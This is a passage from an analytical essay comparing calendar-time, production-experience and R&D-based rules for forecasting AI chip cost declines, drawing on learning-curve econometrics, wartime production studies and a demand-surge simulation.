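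This objection has less force when someone controls production. A government deciding how many solar panels to subsidise wants to know what they will cost if it goes ahead, and it can estimate this with a forecast that takes production as given. The calendar-time rule gives the same cost whatever the government does. However, the production rule's estimate is right only if production causes costs to fall, and hindcasting accuracy doesn't establish that.

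AI growth models are somewhere in between. They calculate chip purchases from output and investment, so a modeller can ask how H would respond to a larger budget. But under the production rule, an error in the model's forecast of chip purchases causes errors in H, and then in automation and output. The published error rates for the production rule don't include any of these errors.

### The missing test of research spending

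None of these tests included research spending, so they don't show how well the R&D rule would have forecast costs. Nagy and colleagues' six formulas use only time and production, Farmer and Lafond forecast from past costs alone, and Lafond and colleagues list research among the important factors that their model omits. The rules in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* use either deployment or time. Magee and colleagues compared time with patents, but they measured how well each fitted past data and didn't make forecasts.

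A basic test of the R&D rule could use existing statistical methods. With λ = 1, the rule makes H a power of cumulative research, so researchers could replace cumulative production with cumulative research and run the same hindcasts. Getting the data would be difficult, because researchers would have to decide whose research counts for dozens of technologies, and that is already hard for chips.

Estimating λ and φ separately would be even harder. Farmer and Lafond expect that adding production, research or patent data will eventually improve forecasts. So far, extra variables have mostly made forecasts worse, as they did in the 2013 test for Nordhaus's formula and for Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's. Lafond and colleagues warn that fitting more than one parameter to series this short often makes forecasts worse. The full R&D rule has three parameters, so even if it correctly describes how chips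 improve, it could forecast worse than a straight line through past prices.

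## Why past data cannot separate the three drivers

The calendar-time rule and the production rule forecast about equally well because cumulative production has usually grown at a fairly steady yearly rate, so costs that fall steadily over time also fall steadily as production grows. Research spending on chips has grown fairly steadily too. Past prices therefore fit all three rules and do little to show modellers what would happen if one driver changed and the others didn't.

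### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed out the overlap between the first two rules in 1979. Suppose cost falls at a yearly rate m while cumulative production Z grows at a yearly rate g:

cost = c₀ · e^(−mt)

Z = Z₀ · e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives

cost = c₀ · (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g, and the derivation does not depend on why costs fell. For example, the cost of a FLOP could fall 28% a year purely because of discoveries in university physics departments, while cumulative chip production happened to grow 50% a year. A plot of cost against production on logarithmic axes would then be a straight line with w = 0.56, an apparent learning rate of 32%.

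Nagy and colleagues estimated w, m and g separately for each of their 62 technologies and found that w was close to m/g. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, although the quality of the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison using yearly changes in cost and production, with similar results:

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (m) | Yearly growth in cumulative production (g) | m/g | Estimated w |
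|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM | 45% | 63% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard disk drives | 59% | 61% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Solar modules | 12% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 29% | 82% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Laser diodes fit worst because their production was the most erratic. The growth rate of their cumulative production had a standard deviation of 63 percentage points, compared with 12 for transistors.

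Such erratic totals are rare, because one unusual year adds little to the sum of all past output. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for how much smoother the total is:

variability of growth in Z ≈ variability of growth in yearly output × √tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. If yearly output grows 30% on average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, growth in cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 8 points. Cumulative production can therefore track calendar time closely even when sales are quite volatile.

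Two series that both trend for decades will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues regressed the level of cost on the level of cumulative production. In about half their technologies, the errors were strongly correlated from one year to the next, a standard warning sign that the high r² could be spurious.

### When falling prices raise sales

The two series can also move together because lower prices attract buyers. If the price of a chip falls 10% a year for unrelated reasons and each 1% fall raises sales by 1%, sales grow 10% a year. Eventually cumulative production also grows 10% a year, and the data show a learning rate of 50% even though production experience did not lower the price. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun explains that steady progress produces this pattern whenever demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price cut always raises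 sales by the same percentage. Other demand curves often produce nearly the same pattern, especially in noisy data.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, works out how large the resulting error is. Let b be the true learning exponent and h the yearly fall in cost from every other cause. Let ε be the elasticity of demand and z the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price, such as growth from rising incomes. Then

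fall in price = h + b × growth in output

growth in output = ε × fall in price + z

Each equation contains the other's result. Solving them together gives

fall in price = (h + b·z)/(1 − ε·b)

growth in output = (ε·h + z)/(1 − ε·b)

A learning-curve regression measures the ratio of the two:

measured exponent = (h + b·z)/(ε·h + z)

Suppose a technology has no learning (b = 0), its cost falls 25% a year from other causes, ε is 1 and other demand growth is 6% a year. The measured exponent is then 0.25/0.31 = 0.81, which implies a learning rate of 43%. An analyst would conclude that a subsidy that doubled cumulative production would cut the cost by 43%, but it would have no effect on cost.

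Slow-moving industries have the same problem. Nordhaus gives an example with h at 1%, z at 4% and ε at 1. Even with no learning, the measured exponent is 0.2. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4. The learning rate then appears to be 24% when it is actually 16%.

The formula is a weighted average of the true exponent b, with weight z, and 1/ε, with weight ε·h. In the example with 25% yearly progress, 1/ε gets about four fifths of the weight, so the regression mostly measures how buyers respond to price. With the elasticity of 1.8 that Irwin and Klenow assumed for memory chips, 1/ε is 0.56. An industry without learning could then appear to have a learning rate of up to 32%.

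The measured exponent is too high as long as b is below 1/ε. The error shrinks when demand grows for reasons unrelated to price. If z were 100% a year instead of 6%, the measured exponent in the example without learning would fall from 0.81 to 0.20. Data from a boom that falling prices didn't cause are therefore more informative than data from steady growth.

Nordhaus counts research, economies of scale and advances in other industries as part of h. An estimated learning exponent can therefore be too high even if the passage of time alone improves nothing. If research spending lowers the cost of chips but the regression includes only production, it attributes the decline to production.

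Leaving a cause out of a regression can also hide learning. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until about 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls accounted for at least part of the rise. Builders may have kept learning after 1970 while the plants they had to build became more complicated. A regression on cumulative capacity alone can't distinguish this from a loss of skill.

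### Adding a time trend

Putting the date and cumulative production in the same regression does not reliably show which one matters. Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts showed that this combination forecasts badly. In a 2011 summary, Nordhaus reports two tests that show how unstable the estimates are.

He first looked at productivity in American business from 1948 to 2007. A time trend alone gave improvement of 1.05% a year, and cumulative output alone gave a learning exponent of 0.28. With both in the regression, the exponent rose to 2.15, which implies that costs fall 77% with each doubling of cumulative output. The time trend then has to lower productivity by about 7% a year to match the actual history. The two huge effects almost cancel, as in the earlier example of overfitting.

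The second test covered 34 industries. Without a time trend, only four had a learning exponent between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considered plausible, and the average was well above that range. When he added a time trend, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones, with a correlation of 0.009.

Whole industries are a harsh test because their products change so much over 60 years. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, their average learning rate for memory chips barely changed, although the rates for some individual generations changed a lot. Sales of each generation rise quickly and then fall as the next one replaces it, so its production departs much further from a steady trend than a whole industry's does.

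Nordhaus worried mainly about modellers using inflated learning rates to choose investments. In a model with learning, buying a unit today also makes later units cheaper, so its true cost is lower than its price. If b is too high, the model overstates this benefit, and its investment plan includes too much of whichever technology has the highest estimated learning rate. With an inflated w, the investment plan from an AI growth model would likewise include buying chips early to make future chips cheaper.

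### Research as a fixed share of sales

The production rule and the R&D rule overlap just as much. Suppose chip companies always spend the same share of their sales on research. Cumulative research is then proportional to cumulative sales, C. With λ = 1, the R&D rule makes H proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r, so

H ∝ C^r

The production rule with experience counted in FLOP gives H ∝ C^(w/(1−w)), as derived earlier. The two rules are identical if

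r = w/(1 − w), or equivalently w = r/(1 + r)

Davidson's research return of 5.2 corresponds to w = 5.2/6.2, or about 0.84, which is a learning rate of 44%. As long as the research share stayed constant, a modeller could replace one rule with the other and get the same H in every year, even if sales boomed or collapsed.

For example, Davidson's estimate is based on H growing 28% a year and research growing 5.4%. If so, sales also grow 5.4%, and the amount of computation sold grows 28% + 5.4% = 33.4%. The ratio of H's growth rate to that of computation sold is 28/33.4, or 0.84.

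Data can also show a return to research when research has no effect. In the example where cost falls 25% a year without any learning, an elasticity of 1 means that total spending on chips doesn't change when they get cheaper. Spending grows only with other demand, at 6% a year, and so does research if companies spend a fixed share of sales on it. Dividing 25% by 6% gives a research return of 4.2, just below the bottom of Davidson's range. The same data give w = 0.81, although neither research nor learning lowered the cost.

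The fixed share can't hold for AI chips on their own. Dean's growth rates imply that spending on AI chips grows at a continuous rate of about 50% a year. If research on AI chips had grown equally fast and r were 5.2, H would have grown about 260% a year instead of 30%. Matching the actual 30% requires r = 0.6, which corresponds to w = 0.37.

A likely explanation is that most of the research that improves AI chips comes from foundries, memory makers and equipment suppliers that serve the whole chip industry, and their budgets have grown much more slowly than AI chip sales. The gap between 0.6 and 5.2 would then come from which companies' sales and research the modeller counts. The recent boom would also have made AI chip production grow faster than total chip research, giving the data variation that steady growth doesn't provide.

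### Production and research in one regression

Energy economists have tried to separate the two drivers with a two-factor learning curve, which includes cumulative research as well as cumulative capacity:

log cost = constant − w · log(cumulative capacity) − r · log(cumulative research)

The coefficient on capacity gives the rate of learning by doing. The coefficient on research gives the rate of learning by research, which is how much cost falls each time cumulative research doubles while capacity stays the same.

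If cumulative production and cumulative research both grow steadily, the data give only one equation for two unknowns, w and r. With capacity counted in FLOP and the growth rates from Davidson's case, any w and r that satisfy 33.4w + 5.4r = 28 fit equally well. Research could account for all of the growth in H (r = 5.2, w = 0), production could account for all of it (w = 0.84, r = 0), or each could account for half (r = 2.6, w = 0.42). A government programme that doubled cumulative research without changing production would multiply H by 37 in the first case, have no effect in the second, and multiply H by 6 in the third.

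Real series are never perfectly steady, so statistical software will still produce estimates. But if the two logarithms have a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors are about seven times as large as they would be for uncorrelated series. Small revisions to the data can then shift the estimated effect from one driver to the other.

Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, estimated two-factor curves for 12 ways of generating electricity. The rates below are the percentages by which cost falls per doubling.

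| Technology | Years | Learning by doing | Learning by research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional coal | 1980–1998 | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 1980–1989 | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 1990–1998 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear (light water reactors) | 1989–2001 | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Onshore wind | 1980–1998 | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Solar thermal | 1985–2001 | 2.2% | 5.3% |

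Jamasb concludes that research generally mattered more than deployment. The research rate is higher in 10 of the 13 estimates (gas turbines count twice), but the individual figures are hard to believe. For gas turbines, the research rate falls from 17.7% to 2.4% from one decade to the next. The nuclear estimates imply very fast learning in an industry whose costs rose over the long run. Nuclear capacity grew slowly in the 1990s, so even a small fall in cost produces a large rate per doubling of capacity.

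The learning rates for solar thermal power are also puzzling. With capacity as the only driver, the rate is 22.5%. Adding research lowers the capacity rate to 2.2%, but the research rate is only 5.3%, which seems too low to account for the difference. The three numbers are consistent only if cumulative research grew more than four times as fast as capacity, or if the different estimation methods created much of the gap.

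Short samples are one cause of such results. Offshore wind has eight years of data, and several other technologies have nine. Jamasb warns that regressions on short series with strong trends can be spurious. His preferred model has a second equation for the effect of cost on capacity, meant to deal with reverse causality. For five of the 13 estimates, he switched to a simpler model because the preferred one gave coefficients with the wrong sign or no statistical significance. This makes the published coefficients more likely to look sensible, so their signs are weak evidence for the theory.

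One problem with the second equation is that, for combined heat and power plants, it implies that a 1% fall in cost raises cumulative capacity by 26%. In several cases, the date also helps explain capacity in this equation but doesn't appear in the cost equation. That identifies the effect of capacity on cost only if costs don't fall with time for other reasons, which assumes from the start that the calendar-time rule is false.

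A two-factor curve also needs a figure for how fast old research loses its value, which can seldom be estimated from price data. Suppose a research programme spends the same amount every year and cost falls 20% between its tenth and twentieth years. If knowledge lasts forever, the research total doubles, so the learning-by-research rate is 20%. If knowledge loses 10% of its value each year, the total rises only 35%, and the same fall in cost implies a rate of 40%. Jamasb left out depreciation and the delay between research and results because he couldn't handle them properly across so many technologies, but leaving out depreciation is equivalent to assuming it is zero.

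### How much variation a better test needs

One remedy is to use first differences, which are yearly changes instead of levels. The test is then whether costs fell faster than usual in years when cumulative production grew faster than usual. This removes the shared trend, but only if the regression includes a constant for steady progress over time. Lafond and colleagues' version has no constant, so the whole trend is counted as an effect of production. They acknowledge that taking differences in this way doesn't solve spurious correlation when production grows smoothly.

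Their published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate what a constant would change. In the table, the trend estimate is m/g, and the last column uses only yearly departures from average growth.

| Technology | Standard deviation of growth in cumulative production (percentage points) | w from the trend | w from yearly departures (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 12 | 0.86 | 0.7 (0.3) |
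| Solar modules | 13 | 0.38 | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Titanium sponge (raw titanium) | 20 | 0.41 | 0.34 (0.10) |
| Wind turbines | 34 | 0.11 | 0.03 (0.03) |

The estimates in the last column should be close to zero if only the date mattered, and should match the trend estimates if only production mattered. Wind turbines look more like the first case and titanium more like the second. The estimates for transistors and solar modules lean towards production but are only a little over two standard errors from zero. The standard errors are also too small wherever shocks persist from year to year, as they did for titanium and wind.

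Even the titanium result doesn't show that production lowered costs. Lafond and colleagues count output with a delay, so this year's growth in experience comes from last year's sales. If prices fell unusually fast last year, sales would have risen, and persistent shocks would tend to make prices fall fast again this year. In the regression, production growth would then appear to precede this year's fall in price, even though last year's fall in price had caused that growth.

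For GPUs, the sample is also too small. Suppose yearly shocks are about 23%, as Farmer and Lafond's relationship implies, and the true w is 0.37, with experience counted in FLOP. With 15 yearly changes, w would differ from zero by two standard errors only if growth in cumulative production varied by about 32 percentage points from year to year. If cumulative production grows 80% a year, as in Dean's forecast, that would require growth in yearly output to vary by about 52 points. If growth in cumulative production varied by only 12 points, as it did for transistors, the test would need about 107 years of data.

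A lasting break in growth is easier to use than yearly wobbles, because shocks partly average out over a long period. If production growth changes and the other causes of progress don't, then

w = change in growth of H / change in growth of cumulative production

With 23% shocks, the difference between two ten-year averages of H's growth has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If w is 0.37, growth in cumulative production would have to change by about 56 points, say from 30% to 86% a year, to produce a difference of two standard errors. Growth in cumulative research would have to change by only four points if the return to research is 5.2, because the supposed effect is so large, and by 11 points if the return is 1.8. These figures assume independent shocks and would be higher if the shocks were persistent.

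A break in production growth is still ambiguous if falling costs caused it. The best evidence would come from an event that raises purchases for reasons unrelated to the technology's cost. Researchers could then compare the extra production with the extra fall in cost, knowing that falling costs had not caused the extra production.

One such event in one industry may not be enough. Over three years, 23% shocks add up to a standard error of about 40%. With w at 0.37, a demand shift would have to multiply cumulative production by about 8.6 beyond its earlier path to stand out by two standard errors, even if researchers knew the earlier trend exactly. The alternative is to find about ten similar products with independent shocks and a doubling in each, which is one attraction of the wartime orders that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) study in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*

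A demand shift still can't separate the effects of production and research if companies respond to larger orders by increasing both. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument by Sinclair and co-authors that experience lowers costs because it raises companies' expectations of future production, and so gives them more reason to invest in research. Separating the two effects requires a second outside shift that changes research without changing sales, such as a government grant or a sudden cut in public funding.

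A modeller who only wants to know how a surge in AI spending would affect H may not need to separate the three drivers. The combined effect of extra chip orders, including the research they fund, is enough if chip companies respond to new orders as they did to past ones. Someone comparing a chip subsidy with a research grant needs to know the separate effects of production and research.

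## What happened where production, research and time moved apart

During the Second World War, American arms production multiplied within two years and later fell again, because military orders changed for reasons that had little to do with cost. Economists can therefore compare how costs moved when production was growing very fast, slowly or hardly at all, without worrying that falling prices caused the differences in growth. Other evidence comes from a chemical company that kept detailed research records and from technologies that improved before anyone sold them in volume.

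### American war production, 1940–1945

American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940, price was one of twelve official criteria for awarding contracts. By March 1942 it was no longer on the list, and speed of delivery came first. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) treats this build-up as a natural experiment because the armed forces' needs determined output.

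Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour hours needed per car kept falling even after the cut. If costs depended only on the current scale of production, they should have risen again. But time was passing as Ford gained experience, so the M-20 alone can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires data on many products whose output rose and fell on different schedules.

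Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. Another has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The last has ten indices of army contract prices, seven of which went into the main estimate. They fitted

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log cumulative production

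where a is a steady monthly fall in cost, whatever the industry produces, and b is the learning exponent.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth in cumulative production | Learning rate | Share of the fall credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 54% |

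Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time were about equally important, and they keep that conclusion in the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). When they left out the time trend, the learning rates rose to 16%, 7% and 12%. An experience curve fitted to the unit costs alone would therefore have nearly doubled the apparent benefit of extra orders.

The estimates are more stable than most because cumulative production and time were less correlated than usual, at between 0.59 and 0.86 depending on the data. Correlation in that range makes standard errors 1.2 to 1.9 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, they would be seven times as large.

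"Time" here covers everything that lowered costs steadily and didn't depend on how many units of a product a company had made. For labour hours it amounts to about 26% a year, far too fast to be ordinary technical progress. New machinery and the country's general switch to mass production probably account for much of it. Research also grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for each product. If research lowered costs, they expect that leaving it out inflated both the time trend and the learning exponent, although they note that military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. The time share is therefore poor evidence for the calendar-time rule, and a supporter of the R&D rule could attribute part of both the time and learning effects to research.

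A modeller also shouldn't assume that production accounts for half of progress in computing, because its share depends on how fast production was growing. If cumulative production of the 523 products had grown half as fast, it would have contributed half as much each month, and its share would have dropped from about 40% to 25%.

The exponents are easier to apply to AI chips than the shares. With Dean's continuous growth of 50% a year in the area of AI chips produced, the exponents imply that costs would fall by only 3% to 11% a year, so most of his 30% yearly gain in computing power per dollar would have to come from something else. This is a rough guide, since nobody knows whether production experience lowers costs as much for chips as it did for bombers.

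### How firm the wartime split is

The even split looks less secure after the robustness checks. In their *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer re-estimate the equation in many ways. The labour-hours results always give experience a role, but the role of time changes a great deal:

| How the labour-hours equation is estimated | Share of the fall credited to time |
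|---|---|
| Monthly changes (main version) | 33% |
| Monthly changes, with experience counted up to the previous month | about 55% |
| Levels of hours and experience | about 6% |
| Levels, allowing for persistent shocks | below zero |

In the last version, hours per unit would have risen over time without the effect of experience. Lafond and colleagues prefer monthly changes because they expect a change in experience to cause a change in cost. That is reasonable, but the other versions aren't obviously wrong.

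The contract prices are weaker evidence. The estimated effect of experience disappeared when each series had its own time trend, but the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate. Seven price indices covering less than four years are too little data to settle the question.

Another problem is that the result depends on how much experience companies had before the war. For the 523 products, Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production as a fraction of wartime production, using 0.21 for aircraft and 1.99 for trucks. If the starting total is small, cumulative production rises steeply in the first months. Costs fell much more slowly, so the estimated effect of experience would be small. If prior experience behind the contract prices was 20 times smaller than they assumed, time would account for the whole fall in costs. A twofold error wouldn't change their main conclusion.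 Modellers of AI chips must similarly decide whether to count graphics chips made for games as earlier experience.

The handbook that supplied the wartime unit costs doesn't clearly define them, and they may or may not already be adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 6% a year after 1942. If they aren't, adjusting them would raise the time share for the wartime products from 60% to 70% or more. However, Lafond and colleagues found that adding an index of producer prices to the regression left their main results unchanged.

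The contracts may also have distorted the relationship between cost and experience in both directions. The government retroactively renegotiated most large contracts and paid companies their actual costs plus a "fair profit", typically 5% to 13%. Companies had little reason to save money under those terms, so learning might be faster in a competitive market. On the other hand, officials often used Wright's law to negotiate aircraft prices, so some prices may have followed an experience curve because the negotiators assumed one.

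Lafond and colleagues argue that the new orders did not lower costs just by filling idle factories, because manufacturers were running close to full capacity. The monthly output figures support this. In the labour data, raising output by 10% lowered hours per unit by only about 0.1% once the regression included experience and time. Monthly output is a poor measure of new machinery, though, so if a plant received better tools as it expanded, the resulting savings would still look like the effect of experience.

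Not all factories behaved like Ford's. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped improving when the plant scaled down production, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues report that this pattern doesn't hold across their data. But their results vary widely between products, and prices of army clothing and other common goods rose during the war.

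The study is hard to apply to chips mainly because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing and its partners froze the main design of the B-17 after building 134 of an eventual 6,981, and separate centres fitted the weapons, which changed more often. This made it easier to compare the labour used to build early and late aircraft. But Nvidia's gains have come mainly from new models, so the closest counterpart to a B-17 factory is a chip factory learning to make one generation of chips, as in Irwin and Klenow's study.

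### What the Liberty shipbuilders learned

American yards launched more than 2,400 Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels, between late 1941 and the end of 1944. The labour needed for each ship fell so much that the programme became a classic case of learning by doing. Rapping (1965) attributed the fall to the experience of workers and their organisations.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used National Archives records of investment in the yards and the quality of the ships, which earlier researchers had lacked. The estimated learning rate depended heavily on whether the regression included investment. Part of the gain in productivity also came from building worse ships. Lafond and colleagues summarise Thompson's result more strongly, saying that labour productivity improved mostly because the yards had more capital.

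An earlier version, Thompson (1997), focused on Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose along with equipment per worker. Quality fell at the same time, as ships became more likely to develop fractures serious enough to endanger their crews.

Equipment makes labour hours a misleading measure of cost. Suppose a ship takes $1 million of labour and $200,000 of equipment. If the yard buys cranes that double the equipment cost and cut labour hours by 40%, the total cost falls by only 17%, from $1.2 million to $1 million. Yards bought their equipment while cumulative output was rising, so in a regression of hours on output, the whole 40% looks like an effect of experience. This is probably one reason why labour hours fell so much faster than unit costs in the wartime data, although the data on hours also came mostly from aircraft, which were improving quickly.

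Gains from better lithography machines can be mistaken for learning, even though chip prices include the cost of equipment. Goldberg and colleagues accept that this can happen in their own estimates. Lafond and colleagues cite Bahk and Gort (1993), who found that the effect of calendar time in factory data disappeared, or even reversed, once the regression included the age of the machinery. Some of the effect researchers attribute to time may therefore also be due to newer machines.

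Computing has a problem similar to the ships' fractures, because smaller number formats make a chip faster but less precise. This is a real saving for software that tolerates the lower precision, but for other software, part of the measured progress comes from a lower-quality product.

The shipyards do provide some support for the production rule, which assumes that experience never wears off. Earlier researchers had found that the yards lost experience quickly. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better records, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found a much slower loss, possibly none. But the evidence covers only a few years of building similar ships. A chipmaker's engineers may remember an old process perfectly and still find that much of what they know doesn't apply to the next one.

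### Why a chemical company did research

The wartime studies can't show whether production lowered costs directly or led companies to do research that lowered them. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) fitted learning curves to 221 speciality chemicals made by one large American company. They then used the company's cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to find out why some costs had fallen faster than others.

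The products with the strongest learning curves were mostly those the company had tried to make more cheaply, especially through process research, which looks for better ways of making an existing product. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* reports that production experience generally neither prompted nor informed this research. If researchers had instead chosen what to work on because of problems on the factory floor, experience could still have been the real cause.

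Cumulative output was related to how much the company expected to sell in future. Suppose a research project costs $500,000 and would cut the cost of making a chemical by $1 a kilogram. If the company expects to sell 100,000 kilograms a year for five years, it only breaks even. If it expects to sell a million kilograms a year, it saves $5 million over the same period, so it will do the project. Chemicals that are expected to sell well have usually sold well in the past, so cost falls most where cumulative output is high, and the data show a learning curve even though nobody learned anything from making the chemical.

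In this account, demand lowers costs, but at different times than under the production rule. A firm order for the next five years can prompt research before the company has produced an extra kilogram. A burst of production that everyone expects to be brief adds to cumulative output but gives the company little reason to do research. Researchers could test this on chips by checking whether costs follow deliveries or follow long-term orders and sales forecasts.

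The evidence comes from one company, which may have chosen to research the products whose costs were easiest to cut. If so, the same research would have achieved less elsewhere. The finding also does not rule out learning from production in general. Speciality chemicals may offer less to learn on the factory floor than chips, where faulty units can make up most of the early output.

But the incentive carries over very well to chips, because higher expected sales spread the fixed cost of a new design or process over more chips. The main difference is that suppliers to the whole chip industry do much of the research, so an AI order that is enormous for Nvidia may matter much less to them.

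Companies also do research to make products better, which can raise the cost of each unit. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Indian firms by Dosi and colleagues (2017), in which industries that did a lot of research tended to have negative learning rates, apparently because they were improving quality. Nvidia's rising prices would also look like negative learning if measured per chip instead of per unit of computation.

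### Progress before there is anything to sell

The production rule doesn't easily explain why some technologies improve when very little is being produced. In a 2017 study of experience curves, Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2015) as evidence that technologies can improve significantly with little accumulated production experience. Funk and Magee studied the period before commercial production, when progress likely comes from a company's own research and from scientific advances made elsewhere.

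The production rule predicts that cost stays the same if cumulative production does. Its defenders can count laboratory samples and pilot batches as production, but teams make these as experiments, so the rule then fits only because the production figures include research. Going from the first sample to the thousandth doubles the total about ten times, which at a 20% learning rate would cut cost by roughly 90%. A growth model that calculates output from chip sales would miss these samples and batches entirely.

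Both the R&D rule and the calendar-time rule allow progress without sales. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find laboratories whose budgets changed sharply.

Chips are an established industry, so Funk and Magee's finding applies to each generation separately. Most of a new chip's advantage over the last one exists before the first customer receives it, because engineers have already finished the design and proved the manufacturing process on test wafers. Sales of the new chip can't have caused this advantage, but sales of earlier chips could have, by paying for the development or by giving engineers experience they could reuse. A modeller who uses production to explain new generations must therefore assume that experience carries over between them, and Irwin and Klenow found little carryover in memory chips.

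### Taking the cost of a solar panel apart

Solar panels are the usual example of a technology that became cheap because governments created demand for it. But their price and cumulative production followed such steady trends that a regression provides little evidence about the cause. An analyst can instead work through the engineering by listing the components of the cost, recording how each one changed and judging which activity was responsible.

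The cost per watt of a panel is its cost per square metre divided by the watts that each square metre produces. The figures below are invented to show the method:

| | Start | End of period 1 | End of period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per square metre | $200 | $100 | $50 |
| Watts per square metre | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Cost per watt | $2.00 | $0.67 | $0.30 |

In the first period, cost per watt fell by $1.33, or two thirds. The share of that fall due to the extra watts depends on the order of calculation. If the analyst counts the extra watts first, they account for $0.67, or half. If the analyst counts the cheaper panel first, the extra watts account for only $0.33, or a quarter. Logarithms avoid this dependence on order because they turn a product into a sum. By that method, the extra watts account for 37%.

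Assigning each improvement to a cause relies more on judgement. More watts per square metre usually means a better solar cell, so the analyst credits research. A larger factory counts as scale, and fewer broken panels count as learning by doing. Thinner silicon wafers are harder to classify, because the idea could have come from a laboratory or from workers adjusting their saws. Assuming thinner wafers caused half the fall in cost per square metre, again measured in logarithms, research accounts for 37% of the first period's progress if the idea came from the factory and 68% if it came from the laboratory.

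In the second period, the extra watts account for only 12%. Cells improved less than before, while the cost of a panel of a given size halved again. Research's share would also have fallen if cells had improved as fast as before but factories had grown faster. Because the share depends on what else changed, a figure from an industry's early years isn't a sound basis for forecasting its later ones. By then, the industry may already have large factories and efficient cells, with less to gain from improving either.

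Prices can change for reasons unrelated to research, scale or learning. Lafond and colleagues cite Candelise and colleagues (2013), who argue that changes within the industry and in international trade repeatedly moved solar prices away from the experience curve. If a silicon shortage raises prices at the start of a period and ends before the period does, the analyst will find a large price fall that was not caused by research or learning. Shortages and changing profit margins affect AI chip prices in the same way.

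The method also does not show why companies built the larger factories or paid for the research. If subsidies for solar panels led them to do both, demand could still have caused most of the progress, even if the decomposition attributes only a small share to learning by doing.

By the same calculation in logarithms, the 200-fold rise in performance from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 accounts for 147% of the gain in performance per dollar, and the 5.5-fold rise in price offsets 47%. Some of the price increase is profit margin, but cheaper production of an unchanged chip clearly wasn't the main source of progress. Breaking down the 200-fold gain further would require estimates of how much came from denser transistors, larger chips, smaller number formats and circuits specialised for AI. All of these required design or process development, which chip sales may have paid for.

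## What each rule predicts when AI demand for chips surges or levels off

If chip sales pay for much of the research behind better chips, an AI boom should eventually make computation cheaper, but the three rules give very different estimates of how much.

### Five years of faster growth

Suppose H has long grown 25% a year, while spending on chips of all kinds has grown 6% a year and research spending 5%. Then, for five years, chip spending grows 40% a year and research spending 17%. The *Takeoff speeds report* has similar figures. Semiconductor revenue grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020, and Davidson guesses that research spending could grow 17% a year once governments and companies recognise how much AI might be worth. Nvidia and ASML increased their research budgets about that fast from 2016 to 2021, although TSMC's grew only 4% to 5% a year.

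Under the calendar-time rule, H rises by a factor of e^(0.25 × 5) = 3.5, just as it would have without the surge.

For the R&D rule, take λ = 1 and a research return of 5. After a long period of 5% growth, cumulative research equals 1/0.05 = 20 years of spending at the current rate. The surge adds

(e^0.85 − 1)/0.17 = 7.9 years' worth.

Cumulative research therefore rises from 20 to 27.9, a factor of 1.394, and H rises by a factor of 1.394^5 = 5.3.

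For the production rule, measure experience by cumulative spending on chips. The exponent that fits the earlier history is 25/6, or 4.17. Cumulative spending starts at 1/0.06 = 16.7 years' worth, and the surge adds

(e^2 − 1)/0.4 = 16.0 years' worth.

Cumulative spending rises by a factor of 1.958, and H by a factor of 1.958^4.17 = 16.

| Rule | H after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Growth rate of H at the end |
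|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time | 1.28 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 25% |
| R&D | 1.30 times | 2.4 times | 5.3 times | 42% |
| Production | 1.35 times | 3.5 times | 16 times | 94% |

Most of the gap between the R&D and production rules arises because sales grow faster than research spending. If research spending also grew 40% a year, the R&D rule would predict a 19-fold rise. After one year, the highest forecast is only 5% above the lowest.

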